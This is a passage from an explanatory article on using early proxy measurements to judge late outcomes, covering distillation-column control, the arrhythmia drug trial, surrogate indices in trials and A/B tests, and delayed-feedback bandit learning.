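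Even with a perfect model, the Smith predictor removes only the delay in feedback on the effects of the controller's own actions. It cannot predict a disturbance U without information about it, so the controller can respond to U only after Y changes. To respond sooner, the controller needs a proxy S that U affects early.

### Holding the proxy constant

The simplest way to use S is to keep it at its target and hope that Y stays at its own. Let S and Y stand for deviations from their targets, and suppose the process is linear and has settled:

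S = a_S A + b_S U

Y = a_Y A + b_Y U

Here a_S and a_Y are the effects of one unit of action, and b_S and b_Y are the effects of one unit of disturbance. Holding S at zero requires A = −(b_S/a_S) U. Putting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (b_Y − a_Y b_S/a_S) U

This is zero for every U only if b_Y/b_S = a_Y/a_S. In other words, the disturbance and the action must affect Y and S in the same ratio. Joseph states the narrower condition that each of them affects S and Y equally, which is the case where both ratios are 1. (A *surrogate*, in medical statistics, is a proxy that meets a statistical condition with a similar purpose.)

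The table shows how much the disturbance matters when a_S = 1, b_S = 1 and a_Y = 2. With these values, keeping S at zero always means setting A = −U.

| b_Y | Y without control | Y with S held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2U | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5U | −0.5U |
| 1 | U | −U |
| −1 | −U | −3U |

In the first row, the ratios match and the error disappears. In the last row, the disturbance moves S and Y in opposite directions, as potassium did in the rice, and bringing S back to its target triples the error in Y.

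Control can help without an exact match. Let r = a_Y b_S/(a_S b_Y), the ratio of the correction Y gets to the correction it needs. Control multiplies the error in Y by |1 − r|, so it reduces the error whenever r is between 0 and 2. The rows of the table have r = 1, 1.33, 2 and −2.

Joseph's tutorial uses a model of a distillation column, from a set of Shell test problems, that comes very close to the condition. One unit of action eventually raises S by 3.66 and Y by 4.05, a ratio of 1.11. One unit of disturbance raises S by 1.27 and Y by 1.44, a ratio of 1.13. Holding S constant would therefore leave an error in Y of 1.44 − 4.05 × 1.27/3.66 = 0.03 per unit of disturbance, about 2 per cent of the uncontrolled error. S responds to an action after a delay of 2 units of time, compared with 27 for Y. In Joseph's simulation, a controller that used only S did better than one that used only Y.

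That model has one disturbance, but real columns have several, each with its own ratio. The mixture boils on a stack of trays, and the substance that boils more easily collects towards the top, so the temperature on a tray indicates the composition there. But a change in pressure also changes the boiling temperature. If a pressure change affects S but not Y, then b_Y is zero, and the controller creates an error in Y when it moves the temperature back to its target.

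Moving the thermometer replaces one problem with another. Mejdell and Skogestad (1991), in *Composition Estimator in a Pilot-Plant Distillation Column Using Multiple Temperatures*, explain that near the ends of a column the product can be so pure that the temperature hardly varies, and noise hides the changes. Further in, the temperature varies more, but it also depends on the composition of the feed and of the product at the other end, so it can give a wrong estimate of the composition being controlled.

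### Using several measurements

One remedy is to estimate Y from several temperatures and control the estimate. Pressure affects all the temperatures in a column by about the same amount, so an estimator that uses the differences between them can cancel much of pressure's effect. Fitting the estimator requires past values of Y, which a laboratory can supply later.

The temperatures tend to rise and fall together, which makes the fitting harder. Suppose two thermometers have always given identical readings. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the past data just as well as weights of 101 and −100. But if one thermometer now reads 0.1°C too high, the estimate changes by 0.05 with the first pair of weights and by about 10 with the second. *Principal component regression* mostly avoids this problem. It first combines the temperatures into a few patterns that account for most of their variation, such as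 the whole column getting warmer, and then fits Y to those patterns. It ignores the small leftover differences, which are mostly noise.

Joseph warns that estimating Y first can waste the proxy's main advantage. In the Shell column, an accurate estimate of the current Y would not move until 27 units of time after a disturbance, because Y itself doesn't move until then. The controller would still react late. This matters less when temperature and composition change at about the same speed and most of the lag is in the analyser. That was the case on Mejdell and Skogestad's column, where they found that an estimator using only current temperatures was good enough.

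### Cancelling the disturbance before it reaches Y

Joseph keeps the name inferential control for a scheme that estimates the effect of the disturbance on Y instead of Y itself. In the linear case, it has three steps:

1. Subtract the effect of the controller's own action from the proxy. This leaves S − a_S A = b_S U.
2. Multiply by b_Y/b_S to get the effect that the disturbance will have on Y, which is b_Y U.
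3. Choose the action that cancels this effect, A = −b_Y U/a_Y.

This scheme works in the harmful case in the table, where b_Y = −1 and U = 1. After subtracting the action's own effect, the controller finds that the disturbance has raised S by 1, which implies that the disturbance will lower Y by 1. The controller chooses A = 0.5, which raises Y by 1 and brings Y back to target. S rises to 1.5 and stays there. The scheme works because the controller uses S as evidence about U and lets S move.

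In the Shell column, the disturbance and the action both take 27 time units to reach Y. A controller that acts as soon as S changes can therefore cancel most of the disturbance before it reaches Y. Joseph compared this scheme with feedback on Y, feedback on S and a cascade (described below), and found that it suppressed the disturbance best. The comparisons used the same model to design the controllers and simulate the column, so they show how well the scheme can work when the model is right.

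If the model is wrong, the error can persist indefinitely. If b_Y in the example is really −0.8 but the controller still assumes −1, it chooses A = 0.5 as before, and Y settles at 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. S doesn't show this error, so the controller can find it only by measuring Y.

### A slow loop around a fast one

In *cascade control*, a fast inner loop keeps S at a target, and a slow outer loop adjusts that target when late measurements of Y differ from its desired value. The error in Y eventually goes to zero if the outer loop keeps adjusting for as long as any error remains, the disturbance stays constant, and the loops are stable. This method doesn't require knowing b_Y or b_S.

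In the harmful case, let s be the target for S. The inner loop sets A = s − U, so Y = 2s − 3U. With U = 1 and s = 0, Y is −3, and the outer loop has to raise s to 1.5 to bring Y to 0. S reached the same value under Joseph's scheme, but the cascade reaches it by trial and error. If the outer loop changes s by −k/2 times the latest measurement of Y, Y follows the delay equation at the start of this section, and the same limit applies to k.

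With a lag of one step and k = 0.25, Y takes the values −3, −3, −2.25, −1.5, −0.94, −0.56. Without control it would have stayed at −1, so the cascade is worse than doing nothing for the first four steps and better afterwards. If U changes every three or four steps, the outer loop never catches up. Joseph likewise says that real cascades need a fast inner loop and disturbances rare enough for the outer loop to settle between them. In the Shell simulation, the long delay in the outer loop kept the cascade from responding quickly.

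### Tests on distillation columns

On a simulated column separating methanol from water, Ahmed and Zhang compared standard PI controllers that used late measurements, a single proxy or estimators. They changed the rate and composition of the feed by 15 per cent at a time and added up the squared errors in the purity of the top and bottom products. The analyser's measurements arrived 5 minutes late, less than the usual lag.

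| What the controller acted on | Top product, squared error | Bottom product, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser, 5 minutes late | 35.9 | 661.8 |
| One tray temperature for each product | 25.2 | 374.0 |
| Estimate from current temperatures | 23.2 | 274.9 |
| Estimate from current and two previous temperatures | 21.8 | 221.7 |

The controller performed worst with the analyser, even though the analyser measured the quantity being controlled. Using a single temperature, an imperfect proxy that was available immediately, nearly halved the squared error in the bottom product. Using estimates from all ten trays reduced the error further. The ranking could depend on the lag, and the analyser was used without a Smith predictor, so the comparison may understate how well control with late measurements can work.

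A controller can also keep an estimate on target while the product itself is off target. In *Inferential Active Disturbance Rejection Control of a Distillation Column*, Al Kalbani and Zhang (2015) simulated a similar column that normally produced 93 per cent methanol at the top and 7 per cent at the bottom. They changed the purity targets several times, then raised the methanol content of the feed by 15 per cent at minute 600 and the feed rate by 15 per cent at minute 1,200.

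They first held the second and eighth trays from the bottom at the temperatures that normally go with the desired purities. For 93 and 7 per cent, these were 85.9°C and 70.5°C. When conditions changed, both products settled well away from their targets, because a given tray temperature no longer corresponded to the same purity.

Next, they estimated both purities from all ten temperatures and controlled the estimates. The top product then stayed very close to its target. The bottom product still settled at the wrong purity after conditions changed, because the estimator had become inaccurate and the controller was keeping the estimate at the target, not the actual purity.

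In the third version, they corrected the estimator with occasional measurements of the actual purity, and the lasting errors in both products disappeared. This is their clearest result because the second and third versions differed only in the correction. The first version also used a different type of controller, so its larger errors may not all be due to using single temperatures. Al Kalbani and Zhang show the results as plots without giving total errors, so the improvements are hard to compare in size.

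### Correcting the estimator with late measurements

The correction that Al Kalbani and Zhang used, known as intermittent mean updating, is a simple form of recalibration. Their estimator has the form

estimated purity = average purity + θ₁ (T₁ − average T₁) + … + θ₁₀ (T₁₀ − average T₁₀)

where T₁ to T₁₀ are the tray temperatures and the weights θ come from past data. For the top product, for example, a 1°C rise on the tenth tray alone lowers the estimate by 0.67 percentage points. When the column settles into a new state, the controller replaces the old averages with the current temperatures and the purity just measured. The estimate is then exactly right for the current state. The weights stay the same.

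This kind of update removes an offset, but it doesn't correct a wrong weight. Suppose purity falls by 0.5 points for each degree, but the estimator uses 0.7. After an update at 80°C the estimate is right, but at 82°C it is 0.4 points too low. The error comes back whenever the column moves to a new state, and the controller has to wait for another measurement to correct it.

Mejdell and Skogestad found something similar on a real column, a pilot plant with 11 trays that separated ethanol from butanol. They built one of their estimators from 17 experiments on the plant itself, using logarithmic versions of the temperatures and purities to make their relation more nearly linear. About half a year later, that estimator was still accurate over a wide range of conditions without correction.

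Another estimator came from 32 simulated runs and needed an offset correction before it could be used. When Mejdell and Skogestad used it to control the column, its estimates followed their targets very well, so the control would have looked excellent to anyone watching only the estimates. But laboratory analysis showed that the bottom product had moved well away from the estimate once the column reached a new operating point.

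They traced most of the difference to one weight, for the tray where the feed enters. In the simulation, the feed arrived at its boiling point, but on the actual column a heater kept it at 91°C. Adjusting that weight made the estimator accurate in both tests. They still thought the simulation-based approach would probably be more useful in practice, because a working factory can rarely run the experiments that the other approach needs. They suggested starting with the simulation and then correcting it with whatever plant data are available.

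A single late measurement can help even when the estimator was not fitted to the kind of disturbance that occurs. Joseph simulated a process in which a machine pulls resin-coated fibres through a heated die, and the resin must be cured to the right degree on leaving. The estimator inferred the cure from changes in heating along the die. It had been fitted to disturbances that act from the moment the resin enters, but the new disturbance affected only resin that was already more than 30 per cent cured. The controller corrected most of the effect but left a steady error. One measurement of the actual cure, 1,000 seconds into the run, removed this error.

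A late measurement should be compared with the estimate made when the sample was taken. Suppose the laboratory takes a sample at 8:00 and reports a purity of 6.0 per cent at 11:00. The estimator gave 5.4 at 8:00 and gives 4.9 by 11:00. The correction should be 6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6, which raises the current estimate to 5.5. Comparing the laboratory result with the 11:00 estimate would give a correction of 1.1, which would count a real change in the product as an error in the estimator. The Skeena manager has to match dates for the same reason. If another sample was already on its way at 11:00, its result will show the same offset of 0.6. Adding that to the first correction would correct one error twice, as the controller did.

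In *Sensor Fusion with Irregular Sampling and Varying Measurement Delays*, Sansana, Rendall and colleagues (2019) studied how often such corrections are needed at a Dow factory. Two distillation columns there had an online analyser and an estimator, each giving the concentration of impurities every hour. Operators also sent a sample to the laboratory every 12 hours for a more accurate but slower measurement. Their method tracks the three sources separately, corrects the less reliable ones for bias and then merges them.

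Sansana and colleagues concluded that the laboratory could analyse one sample every 48 hours instead of every 12 without much loss of accuracy. That would cut routine samples by three quarters. The result comes from one factory, and their conference abstract does not give the errors before and after the change. A process that drifts faster would need more frequent samples. If an estimator drifts by 0.01 percentage points an hour, its error grows to 0.12 points in 12 hours but 0.48 in 48. The team also planned extra laboratory samples for when the online analyser fails or the process behaves abnormally.

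## How can an early measure be shown to stand in for a late outcome?

The Dow factory's laboratory could correct an estimator within days, but someone testing a new drug or a training programme may have to wait years for Y, and meanwhile can judge the treatment only by its effect on S. A *surrogate* is a proxy with a stated statistical condition under which a treatment's effect on S reveals its effect on Y, and correlation between S and Y is not enough to meet that condition.

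In a trial the action A usually takes only two values. Let W be 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest, and suppose that

Y = 2S − 3W

Suppose that before a treatment existed, the late outcome Y was always exactly twice the early measure S, so the two were perfectly correlated. The treatment raises S by 1, which under the old relation would raise Y by 2. But the treatment also lowers Y by 3 without going through S, so Y falls by 1. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for such a case, the *surrogate paradox*, in which the effect on the surrogate has the opposite sign to the long-run effect. More data from before the treatment would not reveal the problem, because the direct effect on Y was absent then.

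### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors whose ventricles produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, on the hypothesis that this would improve survival. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a test of that hypothesis. The early measure, S, was the number of extra beats on a heart recorder, and the late outcome, Y, was survival.

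The design left little doubt that the drugs changed S. The investigators first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and kept only patients in whom one of these drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had met this condition. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

The trial's investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide early because too many of those taking the drugs were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to Journal Watch (1991). The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, gives the causes of death. The last row before the total was calculated by subtraction.

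| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which suppressing the extra beats was supposed to prevent. If the drugs had no effect, a gap that large in arrhythmia deaths would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The drugs must have harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats did not capture. The −3W term in the example represents this harm. The trial doesn't show that extra beats are harmless, or that every drug that suppresses them kills. The investigators continued the trial with only moricizine.

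### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out this kind of failure. W must be independent of Y once S is known, so among units with the same S, knowing which ones were treated does not help predict Y. The invented example violates this condition because, at any given S, Y is 3 lower for treated units. In the engineers' terms, the treatment has to move Y and S in the same ratio as whatever moved them in the past.

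A treatment can violate the condition without having any side effect. David McKenzie describes such a case in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, drawing on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose (with invented numbers) that of every 100 women, 40 always work, 40 never work and 20 work only while they have a subsidy. The subsidy raises employment at age 23 from 40 to 60. Older records show that women who work at 23 also work at 30, so the forecast is 20 more women in work at 30. But those 20 women stop working when the subsidy ends, so the real effect at 30 is zero. Which of the three groups a woman belongs to affects both her employment at 23 (S) and her employment at 30 (Y), and the subsidy changes S only for the group in which S predicts Y poorly.

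A study that measures only S can't confirm Prentice's condition, even with older data. Suppose a trial records W and S and shows that treatment raises S by 1, while an older dataset records S and Y for untreated people and shows that Y equals 2S. Both datasets would look the same whether the truth is Y = 2S or Y = 2S − 3W, because W is 0 for everyone in the older data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the condition has no testable implications when the data are divided this way. A researcher who has W, S and Y for the same people can test it, but by then the late outcome of that treatment is already known, so the test is useful only for a later treatment that works in a similar way.

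### Building a surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures every path from a treatment to Y. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise later earnings partly through skills that tests don't measure. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several early measures into a *surrogate index*, the expected value of Y given all of them. They use a new experiment that records the treatment W and the early measures S but not yet Y, and an older dataset that records S and Y but needn't record any treatment. Both can include X, characteristics that the treatment can't affect, such as age at the start.

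1. In the older data, fit a model that gives the expected Y for each combination of S and X.
2. Use the model to calculate an expected Y for each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose that in older school records each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. In an experiment, small classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. The estimated effect on the chance of finishing high school is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

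The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. Treatment must be random, or as good as random given X. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measures taken together. The two datasets must also be comparable, meaning the relation of Y to S and X is the same in both and the older data cover all the values found in the experiment. According to Athey and colleagues, earlier work relied on comparability without stating it. McKenzie would doubt comparability if, for instance, researchers measured the early effects of job training in Guatemala but used Mexican records to link them to later employment.

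Using several measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks. If the older data come from informative adverts, people who click are often interested and go on to buy. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so the index overestimates its sales. Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce this error, because someone who clicks by mistake soon leaves. For the same reason, using several exams should help when a school might be teaching to one of them.

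An earlier draft of the paper had a mistake in its formulas for the best precision the method can reach. The 2025 version adopts the correct formulas, which Chen and Ritzwoller (2022) derived in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*. The mistake doesn't affect the three steps above.

### How large the bias can be

Let p be the share of people in the experiment who get the treatment, and p(S) the share among those with a given S. Leaving out X, the formulas of Athey and colleagues for the true effect minus the index estimate are:

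bias when Prentice's condition fails = average of d(S) × p(S)(1 − p(S)) / (p(1 − p))

bias when comparability fails = average of g(S) × (p(S) − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here d(S) is the expected Y for treated people minus the expected Y for untreated people with the same S, and g(S) is the expected Y in the experiment minus the expected Y in the older data, again at the same S. If both assumptions fail, the biases add.

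The first bias is small if who got the treatment can almost be told from S, because p(S) is then close to 0 or 1. With a new treatment, however, the second bias grows as the first shrinks. In the example Y = 2S − 3W, d(S) is −3. Suppose half the people get the treatment, and p(S) is 0.8 for half of everyone and 0.2 for the other half. The first bias is −3 × 0.16/0.25 = −1.92. The older data contain nobody with the treatment, so g(S) is −3p(S), and the second bias is −1.08. The total is −3, which is the whole effect that bypasses S, and it would be −3 for any other values of p(S).

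If Y is lower in the experiment than in the other dataset by the same amount at every S, the second bias is zero, because p(S) averages out to p. The shift lowers the true outcomes of both groups equally, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. A difference in the slope of Y on S doesn't cancel, much as updating the average in a distillation column's estimator didn't correct a wrong weight.

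### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s California programme that helped people on welfare find work. The randomised trial in Riverside County had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the following nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate).

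Athey and colleagues then set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them. Their older data covered 13,725 people at the programme's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, but left out who had received the treatment. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. All figures are in percentage points.

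| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index estimate | Standard error of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

The programme's effect faded after the second year, so at six quarters the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true figure. The index came close because the older data showed how much of an early employment gain tends to last.

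With six quarters of data, the index also gave a more precise estimate than the real outcome did. The paper's abstract gives a 35 per cent reduction in the standard error, while the table of results shows a halving, from 1.2 to 0.6. (The same table gives a standard error of 1.0 for the direct estimate, which would fit the abstract better.) The index is more precise because it ignores the variation in Y that the early measures don't predict. But the standard error measures only random error. With two quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 3.3 with a standard error of 0.3, although 3.3 is only about half the true value.

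Athey and colleagues also already knew the long-term effect when they judged six quarters to be enough. A researcher in 1990 would have seen the estimate rise each quarter without knowing where it would stop. As a partial check, McKenzie mentions comparing the index with the measured effects after two, three and four years as they become available.

The full data allow the assumptions to be tested. With six quarters of early data, treated people in Riverside worked 0.4 percentage points more over the nine years than untreated people with the same early record. The standard error was 0.8, so there was no sign that Prentice's condition was violated. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record, with a standard error of 0.4. The index may have worked anyway because a constant shift cancels out, but this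 test measures only the average shift, not whether the slopes also differed.

Without the assumptions, the data would have left a wide range of possible effects. If the researcher drops Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If the researcher drops comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

### Nine long trials

One success in one programme is weak evidence that the method works in general. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the test on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash transfers, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and the last outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, they compared the measured long-term effect with an index estimate that used only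 earlier surveys. They fitted the index to the trial's own control group, which should make the two samples about as comparable as possible.

The index usually underestimated the effect. Across ten versions of the method, the average error was between −0.05 and −0.07 standard deviations of the outcome, while the average true effect was 0.105. The errors also varied widely. For the version that Bernard and colleagues studied most closely, the typical total error was 0.102, almost as large as the average effect. Yet the index's standard errors were on average only 52 per cent as large as those from the trials.

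Bernard and colleagues also measured how well each index predicted Y in the data used to fit it. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and had no clear relation to the size of the error in the estimated effect. An index can predict Y very well from things the treatment doesn't change, such as how well off a family already is, and still miss how the treatment affects Y. Errors were larger when the gap between S and Y was longer and when the treatment was more complicated, but there were too few data to rule out chance.

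One likely reason for the underestimates is that the surveys miss some of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. If deworming raises income through both schooling and social skills, but the surveys record only schooling, the index includes only part of the gain. Bernard and colleagues add that the index pulls its predictions towards the average. When true outcomes differed by 1, predictions differed by only about 0.12. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because even a correct model's predictions leave out chance and so vary less than real outcomes. An unbiased model that explains 12 per cent of the variation in the outcome would also produce the 0.12 figure.

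They suggest treating the index estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. In these trials the estimate is below the true effect on average, but it is often too high in individual trials. If the errors were normally distributed, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. Researchers tend to follow up trials whose early effects were large and seemed likely to last, so other trials may be harder to predict.

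In some settings the bias should go the other way. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers older data in which good early results led to further investment. Suppose a company's records show that each extra early sale goes with 3 later ones, but 1 of the 3 came from discounts the company sent to early buyers. An index built from these records predicts 3 later sales for each early sale from a new advert, when without the discounts there would be 2. The paper's remedy is to estimate the effects of the later investments from the records and allow for them when building the index.

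### Two weeks in place of two months at Netflix

Online companies run thousands of A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare versions of a service, and most need a decision within weeks. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treated groups. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from its daily values over the first 14 days. They then checked whether the predictions would have led to the same decisions as the measured 63-day outcomes.

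The conclusions drawn from the index and from the 63-day figures agreed about 95 per cent of the time. If Netflix launched every change whose effect was positive and statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance, then by using the index it would have launched 65 per cent of the changes that qualified on the 63-day figures. Of the changes it launched using the index, 79 per cent would also have qualified on the 63-day figures, and none would have been significantly harmful at 63 days.

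Agreement of 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 per cent of the 63-day effects were not significant. Always answering "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that about 21 per cent of the 63-day effects were significant, but only 13.5 per cent of the index estimates were. The two must therefore have disagreed in at least 7.5 per cent of cases, which limits agreement to 92.5 per cent.

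The missed launches may still be worth accepting. Netflix would need about one and a half times as many tests to find the same number of good changes with the index, and two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many tests. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and that their effects add up. Predicting Y from S was also fairly easy because S was part of Y, with the first 14 days making up 22 per cent of the 63-day average.

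### Learning from past experiments

Older data on ordinary users can mislead because people with more free time use a service more both now and later. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who broadly agreed that it is better to learn the relation between S and Y from past experiments. The researcher compares each experiment's effect on S with its effect on Y to see whether treatments that raised S also raised Y.

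Chance can create a relation between effects on S and effects on Y where none exists. In a hundred experiments where the treatment does nothing, the treated group will sometimes happen to contain more heavy users, which makes both S and Y look higher, and sometimes fewer, which makes both look lower. A plot of the hundred results would show a strong relation even though every true effect is zero. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on S in one half with the effect on Y in the other. The chance imbalances in the two halves are independent, so they no longer produce a relation.

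This approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few companies have that many. The experts found it hard to improve on the early value of the late outcome itself, which Zhang and colleagues also used.

Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality filters. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

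The workshop's view rests more on experience than on systematic records, which Sigerson and colleagues call scarce. They suspect that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, since reversals are more interesting. But companies also tend to stop experiments that look bad early on, which can hide reversals. If YouTube had stopped its experiment after three weeks, it would not have seen the reversal.

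### After a passed test

If an index passes a test, that supports using it again for similar treatments, on similar people and over a similar lag. The workshop's experts generally agreed that an index works well only within one class of experiment, so an index learned from changes to notifications could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking of posts. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers compared proxies on 123 past tests, chosen for their similarity to the tests they planned to run. Netflix adopted the new proxy that did better.

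The pass offers much less support for a new kind of treatment. The new treatment may affect Y by a path that the earlier ones didn't use, as encainide and flecainide did, and the early data look the same either way. S also can't include the later effects of a treatment that continues after S is measured. For example, a permanent change to an algorithm keeps affecting users after day 14, but S covers only the first 14 days. The index can still work if these later effects follow the pattern of past changes, but Prentice's condition no longer guarantees it.

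The pass is least useful when someone designs the treatment to raise S. One workshop participant described a company that finds that activity at day 7 predicts activity at day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Suppose that in past experiments, every 100 extra users active at day 7 meant 60 extra at day 60. If the notifications bring back 100 people on day 7, the index predicts 60 extra users at day 60, but many of the 100 may have opened the app only to clear the notification. The past experiments did not reveal this problem because none of them had raised S in this way. A team that isn't trying to game the measure can still have a milder version of the problem if it tries many changes and keeps those with the largest effect on S, which is a form of optimisation against a proxy.

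Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires running at least some experiments long enough to measure the late outcome, though even a few are very informative. Some of these experiments should test changes the team picked because they raised the early measure, since those are the changes it will launch.

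## How can a learner use early signals and late outcomes together?

Researchers fit a surrogate index to older data and then use it to judge a new treatment. A learner that makes many choices a day can keep revising its estimate of how the proxy S relates to the late outcome Y as outcomes arrive, but it sees outcomes only for the options it chose.

The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines whose average payouts the gambler doesn't know. In each round, the learner chooses one of K options and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. It never finds out what loss the other options would have given, so it has to try some poor options to find a good one. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always choosing the single best option. If the learner lost 2,300 over 10,000 rounds and the best option would have lost 2,000,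 its regret is 300.

### What a lag costs

Suppose the learner observes each loss d rounds after the choice, where d is the lag L counted in rounds. If losses can change over time in any way at all, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds is of order √((K + d)T), leaving out constants and logarithms. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, credit this result to Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, it gives these figures:

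| Lag d (rounds) | √((K + d)T) | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 387 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1,049 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3,178 | 0.32 |

A lag that is shorter, measured in rounds, than the number of options matters little, because the learner needs many rounds to compare the options anyway, but a longer lag soon matters more than the number of options.

To see where the d comes from, suppose that losses stay the same for blocks of 100 rounds and then change at random. With a lag of 100, the learner makes every choice in a block before it learns anything about that block. In effect it makes 100 choices with losses of up to 100 each, instead of 10,000 choices with losses of up to 1. After n random losses of up to 1, one option will by chance have lost about √n less than the others, and the learner couldn't have known which. Here there are T/d blocks with losses of up to d, so the regret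 is about d × √(T/d) = √(dT), or 1,000.

### Learning two relations at different speeds

An online bookshop wants to recommend ebooks that customers will finish within 90 days. It adds new books every day, and waiting 90 days to judge each one would lose many sales. But the day after a purchase, the shop already knows how far the customer has read. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, use this example to introduce a method that splits the forecast into two parts. They use these symbols:

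| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the item, here a book |
| z | the proxy (S in the notation used so far), here how far the customer has read after a day |
| y | the late outcome (Y), here whether the customer finishes |
| N | the number of possible items |
| D | the delay before y arrives, in rounds |
| T | the total number of rounds |
| h(z given x) | the probability that item x produces proxy z |
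| g(y given z) | the probability that proxy z leads to outcome y |

The forecast multiplies h by g for each possible value of z and adds up the results:

p(y given x) = sum over z of g(y given z) × h(z given x)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 5 per cent of customers who barely start a book on the first day eventually finish it, compared with 20 per cent of those who read a little and 60 per cent of those who read a third or more. The shop learns these rates, g, slowly from all its older books. For a new book, the first day's customers split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between the three groups. The shop learns this split, h, in a day. The forecast is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.205, so about a fifth of the customers should finish the new book.

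Mann and colleagues compare this *factored* forecaster with a direct one that keeps a separate estimate for each item and learns only from y. Both have to predict whatever item comes up, and regret is the extra prediction error compared with the best possible forecaster. The forecaster eventually sees every outcome whatever it predicted, so this isn't a bandit problem. In the worst case, every new item is immediately popular and the direct forecaster makes D predictions about it before seeing any of its outcomes, so its regret over N items grows with D × N.

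The factored forecaster updates h after every round, so a new item costs it only a few poor predictions. It must still wait D rounds to update g, but g doesn't depend on the item, so what it learns from one book applies to all the others. Writing |Z| and |Y| for the numbers of possible proxies and outcomes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most about

D × |Y| × |Z| + N × |Z|

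The delay and the number of items now appear in separate terms. With 1,000 books, a delay of 500 predictions, three proxy values and two outcomes, the sum is 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000, while D × N is 500,000. Most of this advantage comes from bursts of predictions about new items. If items are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the direct forecaster's regret also grows with D + N.

The formula for p leaves x out of g, which assumes that once the shop knows how far a customer has read, the choice of book makes no difference to the late outcome. This is Prentice's condition with the book in place of the treatment. It is unlikely to hold exactly, since reading a third of a short story takes much less effort than reading a third of *War and Peace*. Including the book's length in the proxy makes the forecasts better but gives the shop more proxy values to learn about. Mann and colleagues also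 designed a *residual* version, which corrects g for individual items as their late outcomes arrive.

They tested the three forecasters on about 8,300 software projects on GitHub, predicting whether each would receive at least three updates in the next three weeks. The proxy was the number of updates in the first week. Four and a half weeks into the test, they switched from quiet projects to busy ones, and all three forecasters became less accurate. The two factored versions recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one. The residual version then did better than the plain factored one, whose assumption was slightly wrong.

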